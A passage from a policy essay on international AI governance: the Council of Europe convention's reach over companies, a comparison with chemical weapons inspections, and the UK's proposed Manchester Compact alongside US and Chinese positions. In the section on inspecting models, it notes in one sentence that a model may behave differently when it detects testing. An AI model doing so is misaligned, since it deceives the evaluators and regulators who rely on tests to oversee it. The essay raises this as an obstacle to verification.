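Ukraine could pass the same rules, or it could rely on a voluntary code for letting agencies or on guidance and training. The tenant in Kyiv might still have a claim under Ukrainian discrimination law, and Ukraine cannot use the clause to cut back its existing human rights obligations. But Ukraine would not be in breach merely because she could not find out how the model had scored her.

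Halden has no duties under the treaty in either country, because those duties fall on the two governments. The difference between the two countries may also shrink, since Ukraine is applying to join the EU and would then have to adopt its AI Act.

Every party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about private companies. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which can discuss a weak report but can't fine the government or Halden.

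### Who wanted the choice

All 46 members of the Council of Europe took part in the drafting, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. In early 2023, at American insistence, the governments moved the drafting into a group that outside organisations could not attend, so most of what is known about each government's position comes from documents leaked to the press. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* therefore overstates outside access when it says that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations were closely involved.

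Early drafts of the convention treated public and private bodies alike. The United States wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and let each government decide whether to extend it to companies. Britain, Canada and Japan reportedly supported this position. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default. More than 100 civil society organisations and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected to a treaty that might leave companies out. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted the final compromise and asked member states to apply the treaty fully to companies.

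The Europeans had reasonable grounds for accepting a weaker text to bring in the United States. Congress had passed no general law on private AI, so an American government could not easily have promised to apply the treaty to companies. A treaty without the United States would also have missed most of the leading developers. The Biden administration signed the convention the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it and is now unlikely to join, because the present administration opposes international governance of AI.

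### One ratification of the five it needs

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). By late October, the EU was the only signatory to have ratified it. The Council of Europe explains that the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. If the last came on 20 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

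Fifteen member states have signed the convention, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Of all the signatories, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have declared how they will deal with private companies. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan can wait until they ratify to decide.

European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it on 15 May. In its declaration, the EU chose to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies through the AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier, so a developer that already complies with the Act has nothing new to do. The convention might still matter if the EU later wanted to weaken the Act, since opponents could argue that this would break a treaty.

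The Council of Europe also has a method, called HUDERIA, for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It uses HUDERIA to train officials and as a basis for talks with private developers about the convention. The method could help companies that choose to use it, but none are required to.

### How the chemical weapons treaty gets inside a factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty between states can affect private companies that have done nothing wrong. It has 193 parties, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It covers, for example, a private plant that makes 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas.

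1. The government passes a law. Each party must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids, and must set up a national authority to deal with companies and the OPCW.
2. The plant declares what it makes. For thiodiglycol the threshold is one tonne a year. The plant reports to its government, which reports to the OPCW. In the United States this is a job for BIS, the agency that also licenses chip exports.
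3. Inspectors visit. Above 10 tonnes, the plant is open to routine inspection at 48 hours' notice. The inspectors compare its records with the declaration, look at the equipment and can take samples to check that nobody is making a weapon.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2014 to 2019. Nearly 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so it visited about one in 20 each year. It visited plants that handled riskier chemicals more often.

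The company doesn't sign anything and has no say in whether its government lets the inspectors in. It also doesn't choose or pay the inspectors, unlike the AI developers that will hire their own auditors under the White House accord.

The chemical industry helped design the system and supported it, partly because parties must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. A company could therefore lose sales if its government did not join. The AI convention gives developers no such reason to want their governments to ratify.

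Inspections of declared plants have not stopped governments from cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Routine inspections are much better at making ordinary companies comply than at finding what a state has decided to hide.

### Why a model is harder to inspect

Thiodiglycol has a fixed formula, and any competent laboratory can identify it. No equivalent test exists for a dangerous model. Testers can find its abilities only by trying to draw them out, so the result depends on their skill and the time they have. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Even a sound result can go out of date within days, because the developer can train the model further or connect it to new tools, whereas refitting a chemical plant takes much longer.

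Measuring quantities is also less useful for AI models than for chemicals. Twelve tonnes of a chemical take up space, and an inspector can compare what went into a plant with what came out. A model's weights fit on a few drives and can be copied without removing the original, so an inspector could confirm that a developer has a model but not that nobody else has it.

Inspections can expose trade secrets in both the chemical and AI industries, but the problem is more serious for AI. A chemical company can usually show an inspector its tanks and records without revealing its best process. A model's weights are most of what an AI developer has to sell, and an inspector with full access to them would be an obvious target for spies.

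Some checks are easier with software than with chemical plants. Testers can run the same experiment thousands of times, from another country if necessary, and a developer's logs may record far more than a factory's paperwork. Training the largest models also takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. A treaty that copied the chemical system should therefore probably start by requiring companies to declare their chips and data centres, before turning to the models. It would still miss a stolen copy of a model running on a modest number of machines.

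### Four guardrails for the Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out the proposed Compact on 30 November 2026. He fears that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposal's four "guardrails" are only goals so far, and the table shows what each would probably require in practice.

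| Guardrail | What a developer would have to do | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Monitor its models and be able to stop them | Decide how much control is enough |
| Governments and the public know about the risks | Disclose what it knows and report incidents quickly | Receive the reports and warn those affected |
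| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Give outsiders access to models and records | Decide who is qualified and who sees the results |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Screen customers and block misuse | Support uses in science and medicine, and pursue criminals |

Human control, disclosure and independent checks all depend on what companies do. A government can't monitor a model on a developer's servers or report an incident it hasn't heard about. Only the public benefit guardrail leaves governments much to do by themselves.

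Disclosure is the easiest of these to turn into a rule that outsiders can check, because an agreement could set a deadline and define what counts as an incident. A duty to warn the victim's government would fill the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. Human control is the hardest, because a developer could sincerely promise to keep control of its models without knowing how to do it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

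The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) gives the dates of that meeting as 14 and 15 December. No standards had appeared by 5 December. The standards will be the first real indication of what the Compact would mean for companies. A government could later write a standard into law if it specified which tests to run, how much access to give evaluators and how soon to report a breach. A list of principles would add little to the G7 code.

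For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and has offered them the institute's help with evaluations. Developers can decline this help, just as they can decline any of the institute's testing before release. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld what was then its latest model from the institute.

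### An international agreement before a British law

Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham indicated to MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is no timetable for a bill.

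The government's cyber security bill, now before Parliament, covers a small part of the problem. It would require essential services, data centres and some IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Like Australia's data breach laws, it would place that duty on the organisation under attack, not on a developer whose model broke in. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

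Burnham is aiming for agreement at the leaders' summit Britain will host in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. If Parliament then took a year to pass a law, developers' duties under British law would begin in late 2028 at the earliest. Burnham accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards before the summit. Barker thinks the timetable could shift dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

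Even if Britain waited for a global agreement, it would need its own law to carry out the Compact, just as each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The case for waiting is the business secretary's warning that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone, but the EU and California went ahead without a global agreement, and the leading developers still do business in both. Britain could also ratify the Council of Europe convention, which it signed in 2024, and choose to apply it to companies. That would supply one of the three member-state ratifications the treaty still lacks, and would make it easier to ask other governments for the same commitment.

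Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when countries agreed principles and applied them at home, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). It is a good precedent in that rules agreed without a treaty became binding on private firms. In 2010 G20 leaders endorsed tougher rules on how much capital banks must hold, and banks in the major economies had to raise more capital because their national regulators wrote the rules into domestic requirements. But those regulators already existed and had the power to give banks orders. Outside the EU and China, few governments have an equivalent for AI, and the United States has none at federal level.

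### The United States, China and the companies

The American government had not publicly answered Burnham's proposal by early December, but its general position is clear. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In September the United States hosted a G20 meeting on AI in North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US would press other members not to set up new oversight bodies. Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to public safety. Later that month President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his view even with that of China's president, Xi Jinping.

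This does not rule out an agreement. Burnham has not proposed a new international body, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have already promised internal controls and outside audits. Trump could accept a Compact that described those promises as good practice, but it would not require American developers to do anything they had not already agreed to.

China has not publicly answered either. In July 2025 it proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, so it is less hostile to international bodies than the United States, but Washington wants to prevent this kind of institution. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both China and the United States.

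Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding coordination close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises governments to prepare now for the agreement they might reach after an AI crisis. The bank rules followed a crisis, and California moved towards stricter regulation after the Hugging Face attack. But the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents did not change the American position on global governance, so an international agreement may take a much worse crisis.

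The leading developers sound more willing than either government. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the weekend before the announcement, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that all three companies had called for strict limits on the same day. Those calls are not known to have been a response to the Compact, and a company can call for limits without accepting any particular one.

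The three men had each published a plan for regulation in July. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three favoured independent testing, which matches one of Burnham's guardrails, but they also wanted a body led by the United States and disagreed about Washington's role in it. Such a body could test American models without any agreement at the G20, but persuading China to let it test DeepSeek's would be much harder.
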